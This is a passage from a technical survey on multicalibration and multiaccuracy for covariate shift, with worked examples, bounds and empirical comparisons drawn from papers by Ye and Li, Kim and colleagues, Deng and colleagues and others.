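A correction with the best step size lowers the mean squared error by Δ². Since this error is at most 1 and each correction removes more than α², there can be at most 1/α² corrections if the averages are exact. Ye and Li allow for sampling error and obtain a bound of 4/α² times the total reduction in mean squared error. For the constant predictor in the two-group population, with a possible reduction of 0.04 and a tolerance of 0.01, this bound is 1,600 rounds, although the example needed only eight.

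Ye and Li's sharper result for squared loss explains the gap. The excess error, meaning the squared error above that of the limit, falls by at least a fixed fraction per round, so the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. The fraction depends on κ, the violation found by the auditor divided by the largest violation in the span. At the start of the example, the largest violation is 0.2, for the function that is 1 on A and −1 on B. The auditor finds 0.141, so κ is about 0.71. The theorem then guarantees that the excess error falls by at least an eighth per round, and in the example it falls by half.

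The loss for predicting quantiles does not meet their smoothness condition as they define it, because its score jumps by 1 when the prediction passes the label, although they state that it does too. For non-smooth losses, their appendix gives a slower rate, with the excess loss of an averaged predictor shrinking as 1/√B after B rounds.

The sample size in their analysis grows as

(V + log(B/δ))/α²,

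where V measures the flexibility of the auditor, B is now the number of rounds and δ is the allowed probability of failure. Halving the tolerance takes about four times as much data. Earlier analyses drew a new validation batch in every round, which multiplies the requirement by B. Ye and Li allow the analyst to reuse the same data, but their proof treats each round's predictor as independent of the validation sample. After the first correction that is no longer true, so the stated sample size is probably too optimistic when data are reused.

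Hu, Peale and Shen (2024) deal with this dependence in *Multigroup Robustness* by limiting how many different predictors the loop can produce. Their sample size for a multiaccuracy loop that reuses its data grows as 1/ε⁴ in the tolerance ε, instead of 1/α².

When the loop does stop, Ye and Li show that every h in the span satisfies

|E[h(X)(f(X) − Y)]| ≤ (2α/κ) · ‖h‖,

where ‖h‖ is the root mean square of h and the factor of 2 allows for sampling error. If the density ratio w is in the span, setting h = w bounds the error of the average on the target. For the target with 80% in A, ‖w‖ is about 1.17, and a tolerance of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.033. The predictor in the example ends with an actual error of 0.0075 on that target.

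The bound depends on the typical size of the ratio, not on its maximum. For the earlier target, where a rare group has weight 100, ‖w‖ is only about 3.3. With the same κ, the bound is less than three times as large, whereas a tolerance set for functions between 0 and 1 gave no guarantee for that target.

The problem is that the analyst doesn't know κ. The loop stops when no violations are left, but also when the auditor is too weak to find those that remain. In the second case κ is small and the bound may be useless.

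### Early stopping and accuracy

Every correction makes the predictor more accurate when the averages are exact, but on a finite sample, later corrections increasingly fit noise. Ye and Li studied this with simulated data where a continuous outcome depended nonlinearly on five normally distributed covariates and two binary ones. They ran the loop with one, two or four prediction bands, either on all cases together or separately in the four groups defined by the binary covariates.

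Across a range of step sizes, the predictions were most accurate when the steps added up to nearly the same total. Larger samples allowed more correction before accuracy declined. Cross-validation chose the stopping point well. Rules that wait for several rounds without improvement did slightly worse because they set aside extra data for monitoring.

More groups and bands improved calibration but could slightly increase the squared error. At its best stopping point, the multicalibrated predictor was more accurate than the uncorrected model but less accurate than one improved by ordinary boosting. Ye and Li describe this lower accuracy as a consequence of enforcing calibration. Since the true rates are multicalibrated for every class, the loss of accuracy must come from limited data. Four groups and four bands make 16 cells, each with fewer cases from which to estimate a correction.

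Early stopping also weakens the guarantee. If cross-validation ends the loop while the largest violation is still above α, the bound for the stopping rule does not apply.

In Ye and Li's covariate-shift simulations, tree auditors did much better than constant or linear ones. The six targets were built from the first two covariates, Z1 and Z2, though one also used the binary covariates. Three were subgroups: cases where the product Z1Z2 had an unusually large absolute value, the 20% with the lowest product, and the 15% with the highest score on a formula combining Z1 and Z2. The other three were reweighted populations. One had weights proportional to exp(0.4 · Z2²), one tilted several covariates at once, and one concentrated on cases near Z1 = 1.2 and Z2 = −1.0.

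Clipping the raw weights made some of these targets considerably easier. Without clipping, the density ratio for the first reweighted population would have an infinite root mean square, because exp(0.8 · Z2²) has no finite average when Z2 is normally distributed. The bound at stopping would then guarantee nothing. The upper limit of 10 affects only about 1.6% of source cases, but it lowers the root mean square to about 1.3, not much more than in the two-group example.

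### Measuring multicalibration on finite data

The errors K1 and K2 are population averages and are hard to estimate from a sample. The usual method divides the predictions into bins and compares the average label with the average prediction in each. With 100 cases spread evenly over ten bins, even a perfectly calibrated predictor has an expected estimated error of about 0.1 from chance alone. Wider bins reduce this noise but hide errors that cancel within a bin.

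Guy, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring multi-calibration*, avoid bins by using the Kuiper statistic. They sort the n cases by prediction and add up the differences between label and prediction,

C_j = (1/n) Σ_{i ≤ j} (Y_i − f(X_i)), with C_0 = 0.

The statistic D is the highest value of C_j minus the lowest. It equals the largest absolute total error over any interval of predictions, divided by n, so there is no bin width to choose. But like K1, D can change a lot when the predictions change slightly. Changing the constant predictor from 0.5 to 0.501 in A and 0.499 in B raises D from about 0 to about 0.1.

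To measure multicalibration, Guy and colleagues compute D_k for every group k and take the largest after adjusting for noise:

M = max_k D_k · σ_0/σ_k.

Here σ_k is the standard deviation that the group's total error would have if the predictions were correct, divided by the group's size, and σ_0 is the same quantity for the whole population. If all predictions are 0.5, σ is 0.005 for a population of 10,000 and 0.05 for a group of 100. Chance alone can then give the group an expected D of up to 0.08, and the adjustment reduces this to 0.008, the same as for the whole population. In their experiments on benchmark data, omitting the adjustment made the metric noisy.

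The adjustment also makes M less sensitive to small groups. For a group with a share q of the population and similar predictions, σ_0/σ_k is about √q, so an M of 0.01 is compatible with a D of 0.1 in a group that makes up 1% of the source. If the target consisted mainly of that group, the predictor could be badly calibrated on the target despite its low M. Ye and Li's stopping rule makes the same allowance for small groups.

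The result also depends on the list of groups. For analysts who don't have one, Guy and colleagues generate groups at random. They choose a covariate, keep the cases on one side of its median, and repeat until the group is close to a minimum size, typically about ten cases.

### Comparison with ordinary training

Ordinary training already minimises a loss over many functions, so it may leave few violations to correct. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024) tested this in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?* on five tabular, two language and two image datasets, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups in each. Their models ranged from decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They compared ordinary training alone with training followed by either standard recalibration or multicalibration, and ran multicalibration algorithms more than 45,000 times. They mainly measured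 the worst group's calibration error, using a smoothed version that does not jump when predictions barely change.

Models that were well calibrated after ordinary training also tended to be well calibrated within the groups. On the tabular datasets, multicalibration did not improve the worst-group error of simple neural networks. It helped models that were initially poorly calibrated, and it tended to work best with large amounts of data, as in the image and language tasks. It was also very sensitive to its settings and could overfit unless many settings were tried.

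Standard recalibration sometimes did nearly as well with much less computation. Platt scaling, for example, passes the predictions through a fitted logistic curve, and isotonic regression passes them through a fitted increasing step function. Neither method uses group information or has settings to tune.

Hansen and colleagues also examined how to divide the labelled data between training and correction, and found that the best division can be difficult to identify. A neural network often fits its training cases so closely that an audit on them shows almost no error. The correction then needs cases that the network has not seen, which leaves fewer for training. Ye and Li reuse held-out data from one round to the next, but those cases still cannot help to train the starting model.

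These results are most relevant to distribution shift when the target population is a mixture of the groups tested. A well-trained network may already handle such a target without further correction. Hansen and colleagues chose the groups with fairness in mind, mostly from recorded attributes, so their comparison provides little evidence about density ratios that no combination of those groups can represent.

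### Corrupted training data

The source data may be wrong for some groups, for example because one group answers a survey inaccurately. Ordinary training can then make predictions worse for other groups too. Hu and colleagues consider a learner that must predict either 1 for everyone or 0 for everyone and chooses the more common label. If 5,001 of 10,000 labels are 1, changing two of those 1s to 0 reverses every prediction, including those for groups whose data did not change.

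They call a training method multigroup robust if corruption affects each group's average prediction only to the extent that it changes that group's own data. Let f be the predictor trained on n clean cases and f′ the one trained on the corrupted data. For every group C in a chosen collection, the definition requires

|E[(f(X) − f′(X)) · 1(X ∈ C)]| ≤ (change in the number of positive labels in C)/n + (number of cases added to or removed from C)/n + ε.

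For an untouched group C, the bound reduces to ε. Hu and colleagues prove that an audit-and-correct loop for multiaccuracy, run on the corrupted data, achieves this bound. If corruption leaves the size of the dataset unchanged, ε is four times the loop's tolerance. Because the left-hand side counts only members of C, the average prediction within the group can change by up to ε divided by the group's share of the population. With a tolerance of 0.005, the average in a group that makes up a tenth of the population can change by up to 0.2, and individual predictions can change by more.

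The theorem requires the starting model to come from a finite set of predictors. The sample size must exceed the logarithm of the set's size, divided by 2ε², where ε is now the loop's tolerance. A network with a million 32-bit parameters would need more than 4 billion cases at a tolerance of 0.05, so the guarantee does not cover large networks trained on ordinary datasets.

Hu and colleagues trained logistic regression and a two-layer neural network on US census data to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000. They changed labels from 0 to 1 among White men only. The uncorrected models became increasingly biased for White women and for Black men and women, whose data were unchanged. After correction, the average errors for these groups stayed low and accuracy was similar. The correction also worked against a more targeted attack, in which they added mislabelled cases of White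 men chosen to resemble White women in the data.

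## Estimating averages and prediction intervals in a population never sampled

Suppose researchers have records and outcomes for one hospital's patients and want to estimate how often a complication occurs at a second hospital, which has records but no outcomes. They can reweight the first hospital's patients to resemble the second's and average the outcomes. Or they can train a predictor on the first hospital's data, apply it to every patient at the second and average the predictions. Statisticians call this second method imputation. *Universal adaptability* (Kim, Kern and colleagues, 2022) showed that imputation with a multiaccurate predictor can be about as accurate as reweighting, without a new model for each hospital. Later work extended the idea to prediction intervals, treatment effects and survival times.

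### Propensity-score weighting

Weighting the source outcomes by the density ratio gives the target average, but the ratio is unknown, and estimating two densities over many covariates is difficult. Propensity-score weighting replaces this with a classification problem:

1. Pool the covariates of the source and target cases, and mark each case with the population it came from.
2. Fit a classifier, usually logistic regression, to estimate each case's propensity score σ(x), its probability of coming from the target.
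3. Give each source case the weight σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)).
4. Add up the weighted source outcomes and divide by the sum of the weights.

Suppose we have 1,000 source cases from the two-group population, half of them in A, and 1,000 target cases, 800 of them in A. The pool then contains 1,300 members of A, so σ is 800/1,300 for A and the weight is 800/500 = 1.6. For B, the weight is 200/500 = 0.4. The weighted average is 0.62, the correct value. With only 200 target cases, both weights would be five times smaller, but dividing by their sum would cancel the difference.

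The classifier needs covariate data from the target population, and its weights are valid only for that population. An analyst who serves fifty hospitals therefore needs a sample and a classifier for each, and has to return to the labelled source records every time. Kim and colleagues point out that some communities lack the resources to do this.

The accuracy of the weights also depends on the classifier. In the earlier example, the event rate depends on whether two yes/no covariates agree. They agree more often in the target population than in the source, but each covariate is still "yes" for half the population. Logistic regression without an interaction term therefore cannot distinguish the two populations and gives every source case a weight of 1. The resulting estimate is off by 0.12, the same error that remains when the auditor is limited to decision stumps.

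### Universal adaptability

Let Σ be the class of propensity scores that an analyst is prepared to fit, such as all logistic regressions on the recorded covariates. Each σ in Σ implies a density ratio w_σ = σ/(1 − σ). Kim and colleagues measure how far it is from the true ratio w by the misspecification error

Δ(σ) = E_S[|w_σ(X) − w(X)|].

Suppose f is multiaccurate on the source, with tolerance α, for all the ratios w_σ. (Kim and colleagues call this condition multicalibration but note that it is the weaker version.) Their theorem says that on every target

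|E_T[f(X)] − E_T[Y]| ≤ |E_S[w_σ*(X)Y] − E_T[Y]| + α + Δ(σ*),

where σ* is the member of Σ with the smallest misspecification error. The left-hand side is the error of imputation, and the first term on the right is the error of weighting with σ*. They call a predictor with this kind of guarantee universally adaptable. If Σ contains the true propensity score, Δ(σ*) is zero, weighting is unbiased and imputation is off by at most α.

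Imputation "competes with" weighting in the sense that its error is at most the error of weighting with the best-fitting propensity model, plus an extra term that is small only if Σ fits the shift well. For outcomes and predictions between 0 and 1, the earlier approximation argument already limits imputation's error to α + Δ(σ*), without the weighting term. Weighting's error is at most Δ(σ*), so the two worst-case bounds differ only by α, and either method can do better on a particular target.

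In the earlier example, the analyst expects 75% of the target to be in A, but the share is 80%, so Δ is 0.1 and the weighting estimate is off by 0.02. A predictor that assigns 0.5 to A and 0.9 to B passes the source check for the analyst's weights, but its average on the target is 0.58, an error of 0.04. A predictor that is exact in both groups has no error.

Statisticians often combine the two approaches. They average the predictions over the target and then add a correction, the weighted average of the prediction errors on the source:

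E_T[f(X)] + E_S[ŵ(X)(Y − f(X))],

where ŵ is the estimated ratio. This estimate is called doubly robust because it is correct if either the predictor or the ratio is correct. If f is multiaccurate for ŵ, the correction is at most α, so imputation alone gives nearly the same answer. *Automatic Debiased Machine Learning for Covariate Shifts* (2023) also starts from a regression fitted to training data and estimates averages in differently distributed target data, while correcting the bias that regularisation and model selection introduce.

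### Mortality in two health surveys

Kim and colleagues tested the claim on two American household surveys from the early 1990s. The source was the adult sample of the third National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES), with 20,050 people, and the target was the National Health Interview Survey (NHIS), with 19,738. Death certificates showed who in each survey had died within 15 years, so the researchers could check their estimates against the true target rates. The ten covariates included age, sex, ethnicity, income, smoking and general health.

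The surveys differ in composition. White people make up 43% of the NHANES sample and 76% of the weighted NHIS sample, while people aged 75 or over make up 14% of the NHANES sample and 7% of the weighted NHIS sample. The 15-year mortality rate is 27.7% in NHANES and 17.6% in NHIS, so using the NHANES average as the estimate for NHIS overstates mortality by 10.1 percentage points.

Kim and colleagues compared two forms of weighting, one with a single propensity model for the whole population and one with a separate model for each subgroup. They also trained three random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The first was an ordinary forest fitted to the source data. The second was the same kind of forest corrected for multiaccuracy, with ridge regression (linear regression that shrinks its coefficients) as the auditor. The third was a hybrid, trained on source cases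 weighted by propensity score. The table gives each method's error in percentage points; positive errors mean the estimate was too high.

| Group | True rate in NHIS (%) | Weighting, one model | Weighting, model per group | Hybrid forest | Ordinary forest | Corrected forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 17.57 | 2.37 | – | 0.35 | 1.11 | 0.52 |
| Male | 18.77 | 2.51 | 0.91 | −1.34 | −0.34 | 0.11 |
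| Female | 16.48 | 2.40 | 3.99 | 1.89 | 2.43 | 0.90 |
| Age 18–24 | 2.23 | 0.00 | −0.39 | 5.18 | 6.03 | 1.76 |
| Age 25–44 | 3.86 | −0.20 | −0.41 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Age 45–64 | 17.66 | −0.75 | −0.41 | 0.04 | 0.86 | −0.29 |
| Age 65–69 | 45.52 | −4.23 | −5.23 | −5.40 | −3.52 | −1.99 |
| Age 70–74 | 60.03 | −1.36 | 0.47 | −4.07 | −3.02 | 0.61 |
| Age 75+ | 86.25 | 3.53 | 2.85 | −0.25 | 0.51 | 2.19 |
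| White | 18.70 | 3.53 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 1.03 | 0.69 |
| Black | 18.94 | −4.00 | −0.48 | −1.30 | −0.66 | −0.52 |
| Hispanic | 10.18 | 1.73 | 0.48 | 2.84 | 2.91 | 1.55 |
| Other | 8.96 | −0.02 | −3.54 | 2.44 | 3.52 | −2.06 |

Over the whole target population, the corrected forest was much more accurate than weighting, though the hybrid was slightly better. Across the twelve subgroups, the corrected forest's average absolute error was 1.1 points, compared with 1.7 for weighting with a model per group, 2.0 for weighting with one model and 2.1 for each of the other forests.

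The single weighting model nevertheless beat the corrected forest in three of the twelve groups, and the group-specific weighting models beat it in five, including the Black and Hispanic groups. The corrected forest failed most clearly among people aged 18 to 24. It overstated their mortality by 1.76 percentage points when the true rate was only 2.23%, a relative error of 79%, while weighting was almost exact. The correction also made the forest worse for people aged 75 or over, although it helped in every other group.

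Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The "Other" group has only about 310 people in NHANES, so even an unweighted estimate of its mortality has a standard error of about 2 points. The single weighting model's error of 0.02 for that group must be partly due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the differences in young adults, because NHANES has about 2,800 of them and the standard error is below half a point.

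The theorem does not directly cover the corrected forest if Σ consists of logistic regressions. Logistic regression implies ratios that are exponentials of linear functions, whereas ridge regression uses linear functions to search for errors. The two kinds of function are similar when the shift is mild, because e^z is close to 1 + z for small z, but they diverge as the shift grows.

### Larger shifts in voting data

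Kim and colleagues examined stronger shifts using data from the Pew Research Center. The source data were 31,319 interviews with people who had opted into online surveys, and the reference data were 20,000 observations from high-quality surveys. The outcome was whether a person had voted in the 2014 midterm election, and the covariates were age, sex, education, ethnicity and region.

They fitted a propensity score between the two datasets and raised its odds to a power q to create artificial targets. In the two-group population, where the weight on A is four times the weight on B, q = 2 would make the weight on A 16 times the weight on B and increase A's share of the target from 80% to 94%. They repeated this with three propensity models: a logistic regression, a logistic regression with pairwise interactions, and a decision tree.

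The error of the unadjusted source average grew steadily with q. Weighting stayed nearly unbiased but had a large variance, especially under the logistic shifts. Trimming the extreme propensity scores reduced the variance but led to larger errors when the shift was strong. The ordinary forest also became increasingly biased, and the hybrid forest only partly corrected this bias.

A forest corrected with ridge regression had moderate variance and low error, competitive with weighting. A forest corrected with decision trees had low error when a tree had generated the shift but considerable error under the logistic shifts. An auditor's performance therefore depends on the form of the shift, but someone who publishes one predictor for future use has to choose the auditor before seeing the target population.

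Deng and colleagues suggest using past shifts to learn which ratios to cover. Suppose a Boston hospital wants its predictor to work in San Francisco. Researchers could pair other Boston hospitals with San Francisco hospitals and train a classifier for each pair to tell their patients apart, with all the classifiers sharing the same learned features. The audit would then cover only propensity scores built from those features. This keeps the class of scores small, but it helps only if the new shift involves the same features as the old ones.

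### Prediction intervals

An average says nothing about how far individual outcomes may be from their predictions. A prediction interval does, by giving a range that should contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Deng and colleagues obtain intervals by changing the error in the multiaccuracy condition. Suppose the outcome is continuous and l(x) is a lower bound that should hold with probability 1 − δ. They replace Y − f(X) with the coverage error

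1{l(X) ≤ Y} − (1 − δ),

where 1{...} is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The average of this error is the actual coverage minus the intended coverage.

The reweighting identity applies as before, because for given covariates the chance that Y exceeds the bound is the same in both populations. Suppose a 90% lower bound holds for 95% of group A and 85% of group B. Its coverage is 90% on a source population split equally between the groups, but 93% on a target that is 80% A and 87% on one that is 80% B. If the coverage error on the source, weighted by any h in H, averages to at most α in absolute value, then coverage on the target is within α + β of the intended level, where β is the root mean square distance from the true density ratio to the closest function in H. Applying the procedure to a lower and an upper quantile gives an interval with two ends, but doubles the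 bound on the coverage error.

The HappyMap algorithm is the audit-and-correct loop with this more general error. It converges if the error is the slope of a loss that is smooth on average. The coverage error jumps when the bound passes the outcome, but averaging over outcomes smooths out the jumps if the density of Y given X never exceeds some limit. This condition fails for 0/1 labels. When it holds, the number of rounds grows with the limit.

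Intervals can have correct coverage without being informative. A rule that returns the whole number line for a randomly chosen 90% of cases and an empty interval for the rest has 90% coverage on every target. One can exclude this rule by requiring correct coverage among all cases that receive the same bound, just as multicalibration requires correct averages within each level set. But Deng and colleagues prove that if a method guarantees this exactly from a finite sample, for every possible distribution, its intervals must be infinitely long wherever the bounds vary continuously. Practical versions therefore group the bounds into bins.

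They also show that the correction need not make good intervals much worse. If the initial bound is close to the true quantile in mean square, the corrected bound's mean-square distance from that quantile is at most a constant multiple of the initial bound's, under some conditions on the distribution of outcomes. These are all theoretical results, without experiments.

Conformal prediction, another approach to coverage, sets an interval's width using the errors on held-out cases. Its standard guarantee is for new cases from the same population. Deng and colleagues note that an earlier extension to covariate shift required the exact density ratio, while theirs needs only a class of functions containing a close approximation to it. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès have developed conformal intervals with conditional guarantees, work that Ye and Li say has similar goals to multicalibration for quantiles.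 The transfer argument applies to any of these intervals whose coverage error averages to about zero when weighted by the target's density ratio.

HappyMap also covers the accuracy of individual predictions, by changing the group function instead of the error. Write μ(x) for the true rate at x. Since Y averages to μ(x) among cases with covariates x,

E_T[(f(X) − μ(X))²] = E_S[w(X)(f(X) − μ(X))(f(X) − Y)].

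A predictor whose error is small under the group function w(f − μ) is therefore accurate in mean square on the target. But μ is what the predictor is meant to learn, so Deng and colleagues audit with a class of candidates for μ. The guarantee is only as good as the best candidate, so it requires much more than the guarantee for averages.

### Treatment effects

A treatment effect compares a person's outcome with treatment to the same person's outcome without it, and nobody observes both. In *Multi-Accurate CATE is Robust to Unknown Covariate Shifts*, Kern, Kim and Zhou (2024) estimate the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), which is the average effect for people with covariates x. They fit one predictor to the treated cases and another to the untreated cases, correct each for multiaccuracy on held-out cases from the same group, and subtract the untreated prediction from the treated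 one. Each group has its own multiaccuracy condition, in which the error is still the outcome minus the prediction.

Each predictor has its own shift to the target, because treated people usually differ from untreated ones. The density ratio for the treated group is

w(x) · P(treated)/P(treated | x),

where w is the ratio between the target and the whole source. Suppose the source has equal numbers in A and B, 80% of A and 20% of B receive treatment, and the target is 80% A. The treated group is then already 80% A, so its ratio is 1 everywhere. The untreated group is only 20% A, so its ratio is 4 on A and 0.25 on B. The audit of the second predictor has to cover a much stronger shift than the weights of 1.6 and 0.4 between the two populations would suggest.

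If both audits cover the relevant ratios with tolerance α, the estimated average effect in the target is off by at most 2α. For the same guarantee within subgroups of the target, the audits must cover the products of the ratios and the subgroup functions. Kern and colleagues also prove a version of double robustness for the average effect in the source population. The estimate is approximately correct if either the original outcome models are correct or the audit class contains the inverse treatment probabilities, which the analyst never has to estimate.

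These results assume that the recorded covariates account for everything that affects both treatment and outcome. In Corollary 1, Kern and colleagues claim an error of at most 2α even with hidden confounders, provided the audit class contains the average inverse treatment probability given the covariates x. This bound does not hold in general. Suppose there are no useful covariates, half of the patients are robust and half are frail, and doctors treat 80% of the robust and 20% of the frail. Robust patients recover if and only if they are treated, and frail patients never recover, so the average effect is 0.5. But 80% of treated patients recover, so a predictor that is right on average among them assigns 0.8, and the estimated effect is also 0.8. The average inverse treatment probability is a constant here, so the corollary's condition is met. The proof replaces each patient's weight, the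 inverse treatment probability, with the average weight for patients with the same covariates, which is valid only if the weight is unrelated to who receives treatment and recovers.

A randomised trial is a better solution. Kern and colleagues fit the two outcome predictors to a large observational dataset, where confounding may bias them, and then correct them using data from a small trial. Random assignment removes the confounding from the trial's labels, so the audit can detect the bias. The guarantee depends on the density ratio between the target and the trial, which may be extreme if the trial had strict entry criteria.

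Kern and colleagues tested the approach in simulations with increasingly strong covariate shifts and in a partly simulated study based on the Women's Health Initiative, which ran a large observational study alongside a clinical trial. The correction reduced both bias and mean squared error under shift. They do not recommend it as a replacement for specialised causal methods when the population stays the same, because those methods use the data more efficiently.

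### Survival times

In medical studies, follow-up often ends before the event being studied happens. Researchers then know only that the event had not happened by then, and the patient's record is called censored. Without the true label, they cannot directly apply weighting or the usual audit. Ye and Li (2024), in *Multicalibration for Modeling Censored Survival Data with Universal Adaptability*, create a substitute label for each patient, called a pseudo-observation.

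They start from the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival, which multiplies together the shares of patients under observation who survive each recorded death. With N patients, let Ŝ(t) be the estimated probability of surviving past time t, and Ŝ_−i(t) the estimate without patient i. The pseudo-observation is

θ_i(t) = N · Ŝ(t) − (N − 1) · Ŝ_−i(t),

which measures how much the patient contributes to the estimate. Take four patients and survival past year 3. One of four dies in year 1. The second patient is lost to follow-up in year 2, and one of the remaining two dies in year 3, so the estimate is 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375.

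| Patient | What happened | Estimate without this patient | Pseudo-observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died in year 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | Lost to follow-up in year 2 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 3 | Died in year 3 | 0.67 | −0.5 |
| 4 | Alive in year 4 | 0 | 1.5 |

The pseudo-observations average 0.375, as they should, but two of them lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Individual values are noisy, so an auditor with data on few patients could easily mistake noise for miscalibration. Ye and Li use θ_i − f(X_i) as the error in the audit and apply the same approach to restricted mean survival time, the average time survived up to a fixed limit.

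These pseudo-observations assume that censoring is unrelated to the covariates and to survival, as when a study ends on a fixed date. If censoring depends on recorded covariates, Ye and Li count only the patients whose status at time t is known and divide each patient's outcome by the estimated probability of remaining under observation. For example, if half of the older patients drop out, each one who remains counts double. Neither version corrects for dropout caused by an unrecorded decline in health.

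Universal adaptability has the same form as before, except that weighted pseudo-observations replace weighted labels. Ye and Li report accuracy comparable to that of weighting, and sometimes better, in simulations and in a cardiovascular risk study with two large cohorts.

### Checking the assumptions

All of these methods assume that the source covers the target and that the relation between covariates and outcome is the same in both. Checking the second assumption requires target labels, but an analyst can check coverage with unlabelled target cases because it concerns only the covariates. Propensity scores close to 1 suggest that some kinds of target case are rare or absent in the source. With many covariates the check is less conclusive, because almost every combination of values is unique and the analyst has to rely on a model to judge which cases are similar.

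An analyst can also use unlabelled target cases to check whether the audit covered the right ratio. The analyst estimates the ratio ŵ and computes E_S[ŵ(X)(Y − f(X))] on labelled source cases not used in training. For the birth-month predictor and the target in which everyone in A was born in an even month, this average is −0.16, so the predictions are 0.16 too high on average. The check requires a propensity model for that target and access to the source labels, both of which universal adaptability was supposed to make unnecessary, so a hospital that receives only a published predictor cannot run it.

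As the smoking example showed, we cannot tell from the covariates alone whether their relation to the outcome has changed. In that example, weighting would have given the same wrong average as the predictor, 0.50 instead of 0.45. A random sample of about 400 labelled target cases would be just large enough to detect this gap with reasonable confidence, since its average has a standard error of 0.025. That sample would also estimate the target average directly, without a predictor or weights.

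The health-survey experiment was a favourable case for this assumption because both surveys sampled adults in the same country in the same period and took deaths from the same national register. In the voting experiment, Kim and colleagues strengthened the shift through the covariates alone. Neither experiment tested how the methods perform when people with the same recorded covariates have different outcomes in the two populations.

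## How accurate individual predictions remain

Predictions can be correct on average and still be inaccurate for individuals. In the target population with 80% of people in A, the constant prediction of 0.62 is calibrated, but a doctor who used it to choose each patient's treatment would treat everyone alike.

Squared error captures the problem. If μ(x) is again the true rate at x, then under covariate shift

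E_T[(Y − f(X))²] = E_T[(Y − μ(X))²] + E_T[(f(X) − μ(X))²].

The first term on the right is noise that no predictor can remove, and it equals 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 in both groups of the two-group population. The second term is the excess error, the amount by which f is worse than the best possible predictor. The constant 0.62 is 0.08 too low for A and 0.32 too high for B, so its excess error is 0.8 × 0.08² + 0.2 × 0.32² = 0.0256. The birth-month predictor has an excess error of 0.032.

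Deng and colleagues control the excess error by auditing with candidates for μ. Wu and colleagues instead require the class of group functions to be rich enough to detect any substantial variation in the true rates.

### The weak-learning condition

Multicalibration leaves excess error when cases with different true rates share a prediction and no group function can separate them. In the earlier example where the event rate depends on whether two yes/no covariates agree, predicting 0.5 for everyone is multicalibrated for every sum of functions of a single covariate. Each prediction is still off by 0.2, so the excess error is 0.04 under every covariate shift, even when the average is right.

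Globus-Harris and colleagues exclude such cases with a condition from boosting theory, where a weak learner is a method that does slightly better than a trivial prediction. Here the trivial prediction for a set of cases G is its average label, which is the best constant. Its squared error exceeds that of μ by the variance of μ within G. A class H satisfies the (γ, ρ)-weak-learning condition if, for every G with probability above ρ and variance of μ above γ, some h in H has a squared error on G more than γ below that of the best constant.

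The condition is weak because h needs to improve on the constant only by γ, even if μ improves on it by much more. In the two-group population, μ has variance 0.16a(1 − a) on a set where a share a of the members come from A. With γ = 0.01, the condition therefore applies to sets in which A makes up between about 7% and 93% of the members. The functions that are constant within each group satisfy it, because μ is one of them. Sums of single-covariate functions fail it in the agree-or-differ example, where μ has variance 0.04 but none of these sums improves on the constant.

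With γ and ρ equal to zero, this is the condition given earlier for exact multicalibration to imply full accuracy. For approximate multicalibration, Globus-Harris and colleagues assume that f takes m different values and that H is closed under rescaling and adding constants. If H satisfies the condition with ρ = γ/m, and K2(f, h) ≤ γ³/(16m) for every h in H that stays between −1 and 1, they conclude that the excess error is at most 3γ. Their proof is by contradiction:

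1. Suppose the excess error is above 3γ. The level sets with a share of at most γ/m contain at most γ of the population between them, so they contribute at most γ. Some larger level set must then have an excess error above 2γ.
2. Let v be the prediction on that level set and ȳ its average label. The guarantee for h = 1 keeps v within γ/4 of ȳ. Predicting ȳ instead of v would lower the squared error by less than γ, so even the best constant has an excess error above γ.
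3. By the weak-learning condition, some h in H beats the constant ȳ on the level set by more than γ.
4. An h that predicts this much better has an average of h(X)(Y − ȳ) above γ/2 there. Replacing ȳ with v changes this average by at most γ/4, which leaves a violation above γ/4.
5. The level set therefore adds more than (γ/m) × (γ/4)² = γ³/(16m) to K2(f, h), which contradicts the assumption.

Steps 4 and 5 require an h with values between −1 and 1, but the weak-learning condition only provides some h in H, which may predict well on one level set and take enormous values elsewhere. Requiring the weak learner to be bounded fixes this, and Globus-Harris and colleagues use a condition of this kind in a later theorem.

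They also prove a converse. If H fails the condition on some set G, consider the predictor that equals μ outside G and the average label inside it. This predictor is calibrated, and multicalibrated with tolerance γ, but its excess error is at least γ²/m. There is a large gap between the two results. With γ = 0.01 and m = 10, a tolerance of about 6 × 10⁻⁹ guarantees an excess error of at most 0.03, while the converse shows only that a tolerance of 0.01 can permit an excess error of 0.00001.

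### The risk bound under covariate shift

Wu and colleagues combine this result with the transfer of multicalibration, in a theorem numbered 2.3 in their preprint and 2.4 in the published paper. They consider a set of possible targets that all share the source's p(y | x). H must be closed under multiplication by each target's density ratio, and it must satisfy the weak-learning condition on every target as well as on the source. If, on the source,

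K2(f, h) ≤ γ⁶/(256m²)

for every h in H between −1 and 1, they conclude that the excess error is at most 3γ on every target in the set. One predictor can be nearly optimal on all of them because μ is the same everywhere.

The source tolerance is the square of γ³/(16m), the tolerance in the theorem of Globus-Harris and colleagues. The squared error K2 does not carry over unchanged from source to target, so the proof goes through the absolute error K1:

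| Step | Population | Bound | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Source | K2 ≤ γ⁶/(256m²) | Assumption |
| 2 | Source | K1 ≤ γ³/(16m) | K1 ≤ √K2 |
| 3 | Target | K1 ≤ γ³/(16m) | Transfer by the density ratio |
| 4 | Target | K2 ≤ γ³/(16m) | K2 ≤ K1 when h stays between −1 and 1 |
| 5 | Target | Excess error ≤ 3γ | Weak-learning condition on the target |

Step 3 has a gap. The error K1(f, h) on the target equals K1(f, w · h) on the source. Closure ensures that w · h is in H, but the source guarantee covers only functions with values between −1 and 1, and w · h can be as large as W, the largest value of the density ratio. With weights of 1.6 and 0.4, for example, the constant function 1 becomes w, which reaches 1.6. The full proof in the published paper's appendix applies the transfer lemma to the bounded functions without addressing this gap.

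Dividing w · h by W brings it back into the bounded subset. The target error is then at most W times the source error, and the theorem needs the stricter tolerance

K2(f, h) ≤ γ⁶/(256m²W²).

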